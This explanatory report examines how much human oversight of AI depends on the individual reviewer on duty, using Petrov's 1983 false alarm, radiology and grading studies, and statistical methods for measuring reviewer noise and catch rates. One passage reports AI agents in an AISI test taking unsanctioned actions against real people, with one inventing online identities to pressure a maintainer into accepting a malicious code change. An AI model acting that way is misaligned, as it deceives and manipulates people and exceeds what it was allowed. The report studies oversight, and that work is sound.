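# How much human oversight of AI depends on which person happens to be on duty

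## Why it can matter who is on duty

Human oversight of AI means that a person, here called the reviewer, checks what an AI system does and can approve, correct or stop it. Organisations rely on it where a machine's mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require it for high-risk systems. Reviewers work shifts, take leave, get tired and change jobs, so if an AI system makes the same mistake on Monday and Tuesday, two different people may check it, or the same person may be more tired on one of those days. Whether the mistake gets through could depend on that. The best-known case in which a check seemed to depend on who was on duty took place in a Soviet bunker, before modern AI.

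### Stanislav Petrov's shift, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a secret command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches. The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Oko reported a launch from an American base, then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, he remembered a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" on it, and a reliability rating of "highest". After the fifth reported launch, the message changed to "missile strike".

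Procedure gave him little discretion. His job was to register launches and report them upwards, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He had written that emergency protocol himself, according to a December 2004 interview in the Sun Journal. Radar operators told him that they saw no missiles, but they counted only as a support service. He had roughly ten minutes to act. He rang headquarters and reported a malfunction, without knowing whether he was right. No missiles came, and engineers later concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as the flare of rocket engines.

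Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert. He had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the system reported only five missiles. The radar showed nothing. A target also had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. The Danish journalist Anna Libak (2004) reports in *Nuclear War* that he also told her he had noticed, shortly before midnight, the line between day and night lying across the United States as the satellite came into position, which might have upset its calculations. Still, he put the odds at 50-50 when he spoke to the BBC, and told the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

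Petrov was probably a substitute that night, though the claim rests on a single interview, and he certainly had experience in the role. Libak writes that Petrov was deputy head of an analysis department, not a member of the operations department, and was standing in for a friend that evening. Russia Matters, relying mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, instead describes the night as one of the 12-hour shifts that he regularly worked at the centre to keep up with the system. The two accounts are compatible if he worked such shifts regularly but was filling a gap in the roster that night.

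It is much less clear what his colleagues would have done. In 2013 Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. Nine years earlier he had been more careful, telling Libak that nobody else in the country had ever been in that position, so it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently. The earlier answer is better, because the later one is his own judgment of men who never faced the alert. Even his claim to a civilian education is a little shaky, since the Sun Journal describes him as a military engineer who trained in Kiev.

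Any duty officer could have counted five missiles and heard that the radar showed nothing. But Petrov's suspicion about the 28 or 29 checks came from knowing how the software worked, and he spent most of his working time tuning it. Another officer would therefore have had most of his reasons for doubt but perhaps not all of them, and would still have had to decide whether to go against protocol on roughly even odds that the alarm was false.

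The quality of the report that Soviet leaders received depended on Petrov, but the evidence does not show that he alone saved the world, as the popular version claims. The alert went up the chain automatically. The duty officer at the next level had already seen it when Petrov rang, and told him to calm down and do his job. Several layers of command stood between Petrov and any launch order, and Soviet leaders probably would not have fired on satellite data alone. Even so, in *US and Russian Nuclear Missiles* (McDonald, 2004), Sam Nunn, a former US senator who campaigned to take missiles off high alert, objects to any arrangement in which the safety of two countries depends on one person's heroism or "good judgment".

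Oko was a fixed computer program, not AI in today's sense, and Petrov faced one such alert in his career, while a reviewer of AI may face hundreds of requests in a week. The case doesn't show how often reviewers fail, but it is relevant to AI because the task is similar. A machine reports something with great confidence, a person has a few minutes and partial information to judge it, and the easiest choice is to accept the machine's answer.

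### A maintainer refuses a change, July 2026

A similar recent case involved AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it ran agents through a cyber security challenge with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters deliberately switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source software project. It also invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

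AISI found no real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its own staff noticed the activity through general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after it began. One of the checks that held was the judgment of the maintainer, who was outside the institute and had no part in the test. The maintainer was doing ordinary code review and had no reason to expect an AI agent behind the friendly comments in the discussion.

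AISI's account cannot show whether another maintainer would have said yes, just as Petrov's interviews cannot show what his colleagues would have done. AISI warns that it saw few events, under unusual conditions. People tell both stories because the reviewer got it right. When a reviewer approves a bad change and nobody notices, no incident report follows, so well-known successes are a poor guide to how reliable reviewers are.

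### What a reviewer has to do

A person overseeing an AI system must notice that something deserves attention, judge whether it is wrong, and intervene if it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses a similar breakdown, in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

Noticing, judging and intervening can fail separately. In Petrov's case, a siren alerted him to the apparent attack. His judgment was a guess at even odds, and intervening meant telling his superiors that their new computer was wrong. If he was right about his colleagues, they would have failed to intervene, because officers in the habit of obeying may have doubts but not act on them. The open-source maintainer had no alarm, and had to see that a plausible piece of code was harmful, then keep refusing it while apparent strangers argued for it.

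To stop a fault, a reviewer must notice it, judge it correctly and act on that judgment, so the chances of success at each step multiply. A reviewer who succeeds 90% of the time at each step stops about 73% of faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Suppose one colleague notices only half the faults, another speaks up about only half of those they identify, and both succeed 90% of the time at the other two steps. Each stops about 40% of faults. A manager looking only at the totals would see no difference between them, though the first needs a better display and the second needs permission to disagree.

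Two numbers describe the result. The catch rate is the share of the AI system's real faults that a reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs or actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. (Oko's false alarm in 1983 was a fault in the machine, which Petrov caught. If the missiles had been real, his dismissal of the warning would have been a false alarm in the sense used here.) Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer stops 15 of the faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The catch rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Both numbers are necessary, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every fault but is useless. A reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time in this example but catches no faults.

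Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It lowers the catch rate, and it tends to lower the false alarm rate too, because a reviewer inclined to accept will also accept the sound actions. The bias is easy to miss because a biased reviewer looks quick and agreeable and rarely delays anyone.

### Where people check AI now

Coding agents have made this kind of checking routine. An agent can stop to ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and whoever is at the keyboard answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this makes the user and the overseer the same person, someone who wants the job finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands,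 against 89% for the company's automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The 13.6% is also an average over people. It could equally describe a group in which everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or a group in which one person in seven catches them all, and an organisation's choice of whom to put on duty would affect the catch rate only in the second.

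In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the coding agent started, planned with it, watched it run, and reviewed its code afterwards. They also took shortcuts, for instance treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the researchers conclude that they aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". The interviews can't show what share of errors developers catch, but they suggest that what a human review involves depends on the shortcuts that the particular reviewer habitually takes.

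Elsewhere, reviewers work through a queue. Radiologists on a rota read scans that an AI system has already marked or scored. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for agent developers, lists financial approvals, content moderation and bulk data operations among the common uses of human approval. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers agents that must collect approvals from several reviewers over long periods. When approval takes that long, the person who answers a request may well have come on duty after the agent sent it.

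### Four ways the person can matter

Some reviewers may be consistently better than others because they know more, trained differently, or need less evidence before they stop something. Petrov's remark about his colleagues is a claim about lasting differences like these. Such differences don't always reflect skill. Two equally perceptive reviewers can differ in how readily they intervene, and then the one with the higher catch rate will usually also have the higher false alarm rate.

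The same reviewer also changes during a shift. Long hours and lost sleep cause fatigue. Even a rested reviewer can become habituated and scrutinize requests less after seeing many similar, mostly harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues collect reports of "approval fatigue" among people who supervise agents, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who let a system do the work gradually lose the skill they would need to correct it. The argument is plausible and draws on decades of automation research and early studies of AI use, but measuring reviewers of AI agents directly over months or years would make it much stronger.

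Information can also be lost between shifts, even when the people on both are competent. In January 1995 Norway warned Russia of a coming rocket launch, but the warning did not reach the next shift at a Russian command post. In Frontline's *Colonel Robert Bykov*, an interview with a retired officer of Russia's missile forces, Bykov says that the launch surprised the officers on duty and that orders went out to raise the readiness of some forces. Three to five minutes passed before the officers could see that the rocket was not heading toward them. Bykov blames the handover between shifts, and says the outgoing officers should have both written the warning down and said it aloud. He had left the service in 1991 and was not in the room, so his account is an informed outsider's reconstruction. If he is right, sharper officers would have helped only a little, because they would not have received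 the warning either.

Finally, the person on duty may be unfamiliar with the work. A substitute, meaning a reviewer covering someone else's usual duty, may not know the system's quirks, whom to call, or how the rest of the team works. The same problem can arise without a change of staff when the work itself changes. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too heavily on AI in tasks slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. But a substitute may also know the system better than the regular reviewer. Petrov was filling in for a friend, but he came from the department that tuned the warning software and may have understood its weaknesses better than his friend did.

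Fixing one of these four problems can make others worse. To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long-running oversight over several people. But shorter shifts mean more handovers, at which information can be lost, and rotation puts more people on work they know less well.

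## Measuring how much the result depends on the reviewer

An average, such as the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, does not show how individual reviewers differ. To measure this, an organisation has to collect results for each reviewer and work out how much of the difference is due to skill, strictness, day-to-day variation, the difficulty of the cases and luck. Most of the methods come from research on exam marking, criminal sentencing and medicine, and the arithmetic is the same for AI oversight.

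### Level, pattern and occasion

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. Bias, by contrast, is the average error in one direction. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to cancer radiotherapy and give its two main formulas:

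mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total noise in an organisation's decisions. Level noise comes from differences between reviewers' averages, as when one reviewer stops 12% of an agent's actions and another stops 4% of the same actions. Pattern noise is the disagreement about particular cases that remains after allowing for those averages. For example, one reviewer may be strict about file deletion and relaxed about network access, while a colleague is the opposite.

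Some pattern noise lasts and some does not. A reviewer may approve a command at five in the morning that she would have stopped at ten. Wahid and colleagues class this occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, so the full split is:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise and stable pattern noise are both lasting differences between reviewers. Occasion noise is the difference between one reviewer's judgments of the same case at different times.

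Because the terms are squared before they are added, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. Suppose reviewers score the risk of each action from 0 to 100, with level noise of 4 points, stable pattern noise of 12 and occasion noise of 3. The total noise is 13 points, the square root of 16 + 144 + 9. Even if perfect rest and shift schedules eliminated occasion noise, the total would fall only to 12.6. This organisation would gain far more by getting its reviewers to agree on which kinds of action are dangerous.

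Oversight can have low noise and still be poor. If automation bias affects every reviewer equally, the catch rate is poor no matter who is on duty. If it affects only some reviewers, the catch rate varies with who is on duty, and the bias shows up as noise. Wahid and colleagues make this point about psychological biases in general.

To measure these quantities, an organisation needs several reviewers to judge the same cases. Their decisions go in a table with a row for each reviewer and a column for each case. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines level noise as the standard deviation of the row averages. Level noise can be zero even when reviewers disagree, contrary to the paper's statement that it is zero only when all the judges decide identically. For example, if one reviewer stops five of ten actions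 and another stops only the other five, they disagree about every case, but their averages are equal. Their level noise is therefore zero, and all their disagreement is pattern noise.

Kejriwal and colleagues also note that occasion noise is hard to separate from other variation the table leaves unexplained. The direct way to measure occasion noise is to show reviewers the same case again once they have forgotten it. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports that radiologists are more consistent with themselves than with one another, so at least some pattern noise is stable.

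### Generalizability theory

Educational testers had been splitting variation this way for decades. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to measure how much a score depends on the examiner, the question and other conditions of the test. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module, uses an invented example in which several people write essays on several prompts and several raters mark each essay. The variance of the marks (the square of their standard deviation) has seven parts: one each for writers, prompts and raters, three for the pairings between them, and a remainder.

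The rater part, 0.02 in Brennan's figures, is level noise squared, because it measures how much raters differ in stringency. The writer-by-rater part, 0.04, belongs to pattern noise, because it measures how differently raters rank the same writers. The prompts matter much more, at 0.06 for differences in difficulty and 0.15 for writers doing better on some prompts than on others. Brennan therefore finds that extra prompts improve the measurement faster than extra raters do, and that a fourth rater adds almost nothing. An organisation could do the same calculation before hiring more reviewers.

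A study's design limits which sources of variance can be separated. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), human raters scored language learners' responses. Differences between responses accounted for 62% of the variance (0.871), differences between raters for 10% (0.145), and everything else for 28% (0.391). The last share combines stable disagreement about particular responses with momentary inconsistency, and separating the two would require a second round of ratings.

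The same tutorial gives a reliability of 0.69 for a single rater, but this measures how well one rater ranks the responses and excludes severity. Severity matters for approvals because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can rank every action identically and still stop different ones. Counting severity as error, as Brennan recommends for absolute decisions, lowers the reliability to 0.62 (0.871 divided by the total of 1.407).

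When comparing reviewers, it is important to test them on more than one day. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) uses hypothetical data on five soldiers who load and unload a revolver on two occasions while four observers time them. The variance between soldiers is 14.10, and the soldier-by-occasion variance, which reflects how much their relative standing shifts between sessions, is 9.55. Anyone who tested them on a single day would see only the sum, 23.65, and might take it all for lasting differences, although 40% of it would not persist. A company that tests its reviewers in a single sitting can make the same mistake.

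### Skill and strictness

Call the reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 actions Ana, and give her two colleagues who see the same actions.

| Reviewer | Faulty actions stopped (of 20) | Sound actions stopped (of 980) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 49 | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 5 | 59 | 25% | 6% | 0.88 | 1.11 |
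| Carla | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1% | 2.32 | 1.16 |

Ana and Ben each stop 64 actions and approve 936. They look the same in a log of approvals, but Ana catches three times as many faults as Ben.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. The theory assumes that each action looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer stops every action above some threshold. Faulty actions look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for people working with automated classifiers. The criterion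 is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages, with lower values meaning a stricter reviewer, who needs less evidence to stop an action.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formulas assume that reviewers' impressions of faulty and sound actions follow normal curves of equal width, which is only approximately true.

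Ana and Carla have the same sensitivity, and Carla catches fewer faults only because she wants stronger evidence. Instructing her to stop actions on weaker evidence could bring her to Ana's results. Ben is about as lenient as Carla but much worse at telling faulty actions from sound ones. If he became strict enough to match Ana's catch rate of 75%, he would also stop about 42% of the sound actions. He needs training or better information on his screen.

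Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single accuracy score mixes the two qualities. They had five language models accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. As the account went from absent to most detailed, the share of errors caught rose only from 99.3% to 100%, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96%. Judged by the catch rate alone, oversight would have seemed to improve slightly. We can learn little about people from the size of the effect, since the overseers were models.

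Making every reviewer stop the same share of actions can be a mistake. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, show that if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, a less skilled person may be right to flag more cases. They studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia and found that those who flagged more patients also missed more cases. Differences in strictness alone could not produce this pattern, because among equally skilled people, whoever flags more should miss fewer.

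Their study also had to deal with missing evidence, which is a problem in AI oversight too. Once a patient had received antibiotics, it was often impossible to tell whether the patient had really had pneumonia. Similarly, an action that a reviewer stops never runs, so often nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Chan and colleagues work out the missing figure by subtraction. For example, if 2% of all actions are faulty, and faults that Ana let through later come to light in 0.5% of actions, she must have stopped the other 1.5%. If she stopped 6.4% of actions in total, the remaining 4.9% were false alarms.

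That works only if missed faults eventually come to light and every reviewer receives the same 2%. Seeded tests, in which the organisation places known faults among real work, remove the first requirement because the tester already knows the answers. The tester should also include cases known to be sound, to measure false alarms.

### Taking out luck

Suppose ten reviewers each take 100 seeded tests. They catch 80% of the faults on average, and the standard deviation of their catch rates is 12 percentage points. Some of that spread is luck, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% might catch 77 faults in one set of 100 and 84 in another.

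The variance that luck produces in a pass rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of tests. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, equivalent to a standard deviation of 4 points. Standard deviations can't be subtracted from each other directly, but variances can if luck is independent of skill:

0.0144 (observed) − 0.0016 (luck) = 0.0128

The square root of 0.0128 is 0.113, so the true spread is about 11 points, and luck explains little of the observed 12. With only 20 tests per reviewer, the luck variance would be 0.008, and the same observed spread would mean a true spread of 8 points.

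Rankings are especially misleading if they aren't corrected for chance. If ten reviewers all had a true success rate of 80%, the best and worst scores on 100 tests would typically differ by about 12 points. A manager might then reward one reviewer and retrain another because of a difference that was due only to chance.

RAND's *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial by John Adams on scoring doctors, defines reliability as the true variance divided by the observed variance. For the ten reviewers it is 0.0128 / 0.0144, or 0.89, and with 20 tests each it would be 0.44. Adams cites a rule of thumb that conclusions about individuals need a reliability of 0.9, while 0.7 to 0.8 is enough for groups. If an organisation labels the top quarter of scorers as high performers, Adams calculates that it will wrongly leave out 16% of the people who belong there at a reliability of 0.9,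 and 39% at 0.5. The tests on the ten reviewers are therefore better evidence that the team is uneven than that a particular reviewer falls short, and certifying an individual can take more tests.

Reliability also depends on how much the reviewers differ. If all ten had true catch rates between 94% and 96%, they would be hard to rank accurately even with a long test, but there would also be little reason to rank them.

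Ten people are also a small sample of reviewers. If true catch rates follow a normal curve, these results are compatible with a true spread from about 7 to 22 points. Testing more people would narrow that range, but testing the same ten for longer would hardly help. If each person took all 100 tests on one day, the 11 points still include differences between occasions, as the soldiers' times did.

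### Why cases must be assigned at random

Even when reviewers' catch rates differ by more than chance would explain, the difference may come from how hard their cases were. Suppose all reviewers are equally good and catch 95% of easy faults and 55% of hard ones. If 80% of faults are easy on the day shift but only 30% are easy on the night shift, the day shift will catch 87% and the night shift 67%. This 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases, and more data would only make it look more certain. RAND gives the same warning about doctors, whose scores can differ reliably because their patients differ. Managers can create the problem by sending the hardest cases to the best reviewer, who may then have the worst score.

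The largest recent analysis of this kind is *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026), which covers 239,521 ratings of published research, mostly biomedical, by 12,649 experts. Differences in the experts' severity accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between the papers for 18%. In a fuller model, which let each expert weigh qualities such as novelty differently, the experts accounted for 61% and the papers and their journals for 7%.

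Those figures are hard to interpret because the experts chose which papers to rate. An expert who rates only breakthroughs will look generous even if they apply the same standard as everyone else. At least three-quarters of the papers also had only one rating, with no second opinion to compare it with. Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis on papers with at least two raters and found much the same pattern, though severity mattered less. That check addresses the shortage of ratings but not the experts' choice of papers. The papers had also passed a quality threshold before anyone rated them, so there was less difference between them to find.

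Random assignment solves the problem because, over many cases, it gives every reviewer the same mix, including differences that nobody recorded. Chan and colleagues studied emergency X-rays, which generally went to whoever was on call instead of being assigned at random. They compared radiologists within the same place and time, and checked that patients' characteristics did little to predict who read the scan. An organisation that controls its own queue can assign each case at random to one of the reviewers on duty.

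Random assignment within a shift can't show whether oversight is worse at night than during the day, because different faults may arise at night. To compare the two, the organisation can give reviewers comparable seeded tests at both times, preferably using the same people so that it doesn't mistake differences between reviewers for an effect of the hour.

### What an agreement score shows

Studies of reviewers often report only how far they agree. Fleiss' kappa, a common score for three or more people, compares how often they give a case the same label with how often they would match by chance, given how common each label is:

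kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for three reviewers who sorted 125 actions by a coding agent according to risk. A language model played all three reviewers, so this result doesn't estimate how much people would agree. The "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45, but the kappa doesn't show this large difference in how often they chose that label.

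Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for what is risky. That may be true of many borderline actions, but disagreement between reviewers alone doesn't prove it, because one of them may be wrong.

Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, either. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 faults, several reviewers could all stop the same 20 sound actions and approve every faulty one. Their kappa would be 1 and their catch rate would be zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, tests stability and validity separately, and a test of human reviewers should do the same.

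Kappa also depends on how often reviewers use each label. If two reviewers each stop 20 of 1,000 actions, and 10 of those stops are on the same actions, they agree on 98% of the actions, yet kappa is only 0.49. If they agreed on 98% while each stopping half of the actions, kappa would be 0.96. Comparing two teams' kappas is therefore risky when one team sees far more faults than the other. A low kappa is a good reason to look for the cause of the disagreement, but finding it requires the variance split and the two error rates.

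### When the spread between reviewers matters

Suppose 100 faults are split evenly between two shifts, one that catches 90% of faults and one that catches 50%. The stronger shift misses 5 and the weaker one misses 25, for a total of 30. A team in which everyone caught 70% would also miss 30, so the average catch rate gives the correct total.

Now suppose a bad software update causes all 100 faults within a single shift. The uneven team misses either 10 or 50 of them, depending on who is on duty, though its average over many such updates is still 30. If the organisation can repair up to 40 bad outcomes before customers suffer, the team whose reviewers all catch 70% of faults always stays within that limit, while the uneven team exceeds it half the time.

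The average catch rate is enough when faults are many, small and evenly spread, but not when they are rare, clustered or irreversible. AI faults can easily cluster, because many copies of an agent may run on the same model and receive the same update. In the AISI tests, too, all the unsanctioned actions occurred in fewer than a tenth of the runs.

If a single fault would be irreversible and could come at any time, the chance of missing it is 30% with either team, so on that measure the uneven team is no worse. But later catches can't make up for a miss. The 30% also assumes that the timing is random, and an attacker who knows the roster can wait for the weaker shift and have a 50% chance of getting through. If the organisation has measured the shifts separately, it can release updates when the stronger one is on duty.

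## Lasting differences between reviewers

Most studies of how people respond to the same AI come from radiology, where software has marked scans for years and many radiologists can read the same image. Unlike someone approving an agent's actions, a radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI only advises. But both have to decide whether the AI is wrong in a particular case, so findings about how much people differ should apply to AI oversight better than the exact percentages do.

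### The same AI helps some radiologists and harms others

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment with 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 conditions that can appear on a chest X-ray. Each radiologist read some cases with AI and some without, and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the patient had each condition. In the cases with AI, they also saw the AI's own probability. The researchers measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and a reference probability, and the AI's effect as the change in that error.

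Averaged over all conditions, radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse with AI to 1.4 points better. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, one radiologist did 8.9 points worse with AI and another did 5.6 points better.

Part of that range is luck, because each radiologist read only 60 cases. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average. After the correction, the half of the group that did better with AI still improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

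The researchers used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit more. Those they expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those they expected to benefit less improved by 0.09, so a manager could not have used these details from a CV to tell who would benefit more.

Radiologists' skill without AI was no better at predicting how much they gained from it. Yu and colleagues found no reliable relationship when they measured skill and gain on different cases. When the same cases are used for both, weaker radiologists seem to gain more because of regression to the mean. Someone who was unlucky on the unassisted cases will usually do better on the next measurement, with or without AI. An organisation that gives AI to its worst scorers and then retests them could easily mistake this for a benefit of AI.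 Radiologists who were better without AI were still better with it, so AI did not bring the group to the same level.

The AI's accuracy mattered far more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 17 points, although this happened in only 371 readings.

Hospital records show a similar spread in everyday work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight sites of one American health system. Radiologists rejected 16% of its flags on average, but even five years after the tool arrived, some rejected about half and others almost none. Experience again had no clear relationship with the rejection rate. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but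 the difference was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested several characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

The extremes probably exaggerate how much these radiologists differ. The AI flagged roughly 6,700 scans, an average of about 36 for each of the 187 radiologists who worked with it. The quarter who read the fewest scans typically read seven, so many of them would have seen one flag or none. A radiologist who rejected half of the flags may have seen only two.

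A rejection rate also doesn't show whether the reviewer is careful. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts to look at the evidence. The groups that did this least (8% of alerts) and most (45%) each rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between (26%) rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group mostly bypassed the AI and the second actively checked it. If so, a reviewer who oversees the system can have the same rejection rate as one who mostly bypasses it.

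### Differences that appear only when the AI is wrong

In a well-known 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was making suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the AI and deliberately made 12 of its suggestions wrong.

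| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time. If an AI were wrong in 2% of cases, the least experienced group would be right about 78.5% of the time overall and the most experienced about 81.6%, a gap that a manager might reasonably ignore. An organisation therefore has to test people on cases the AI gets wrong to find out who catches its errors.

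The experiment was small, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that it had no comparison with reading without AI, so some of the drop may have come from harder images rather than the bad advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of the failure therefore happened because readers had not looked properly, before they could consider whether to disagree with the AI.

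Experience also seems to matter in a 2025 study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. Where a reader and the AI disagreed, consultants were right in 45% of cases, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. These figures may overstate how well consultants judge the AI, since juniors make more mistakes of their own and each one creates a disagreement in which the AI is right.

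These results can be reconciled with those of Yu and colleagues, who asked who gains from AI across all cases, in most of which the AI was roughly right. Dratsch and colleagues asked who resists the AI when it is wrong, which is closer to what an overseer has to do. Experience could be useless for predicting who gains overall and still help reviewers resist the AI's errors. There is little evidence that it helps in this way, though, and it doesn't do so in every profession. In an experiment reported by Digital Health Insights, doctors kept believing an AI's wrong classification of patients even as the results of treatment contradicted it, and they did no better than lay people had in an earlier version of the experiment.

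### An error that took no expertise to see

In the mammography experiments, a radiologist could fail because the image was hard to read. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI had.

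When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

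The other numbers are at least as worrying as the 22% that has attracted attention. The original error was 3 points, and teachers removed only a little over half of it when they thought a colleague had made it and a little under half when they thought an AI had. Most of the failure to correct the grade therefore had nothing to do with AI. People are reluctant to move far from a number they have already been given, and an approval screen that presents an action as ready to go has the same effect.

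The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among their counterparts. The confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* therefore overstates the result when it says that the people most likely to champion AI are the least likely to catch its errors. Teaching experience made no significant difference. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment can compare groups but can't show whether a particular teacher would defer again the next day.

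The proposed explanation is even less certain. The researchers attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's, whether the grade was harsh or lenient, and it is hard to see how both can be true. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The main result doesn't depend on the explanation, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

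### How often an override is right

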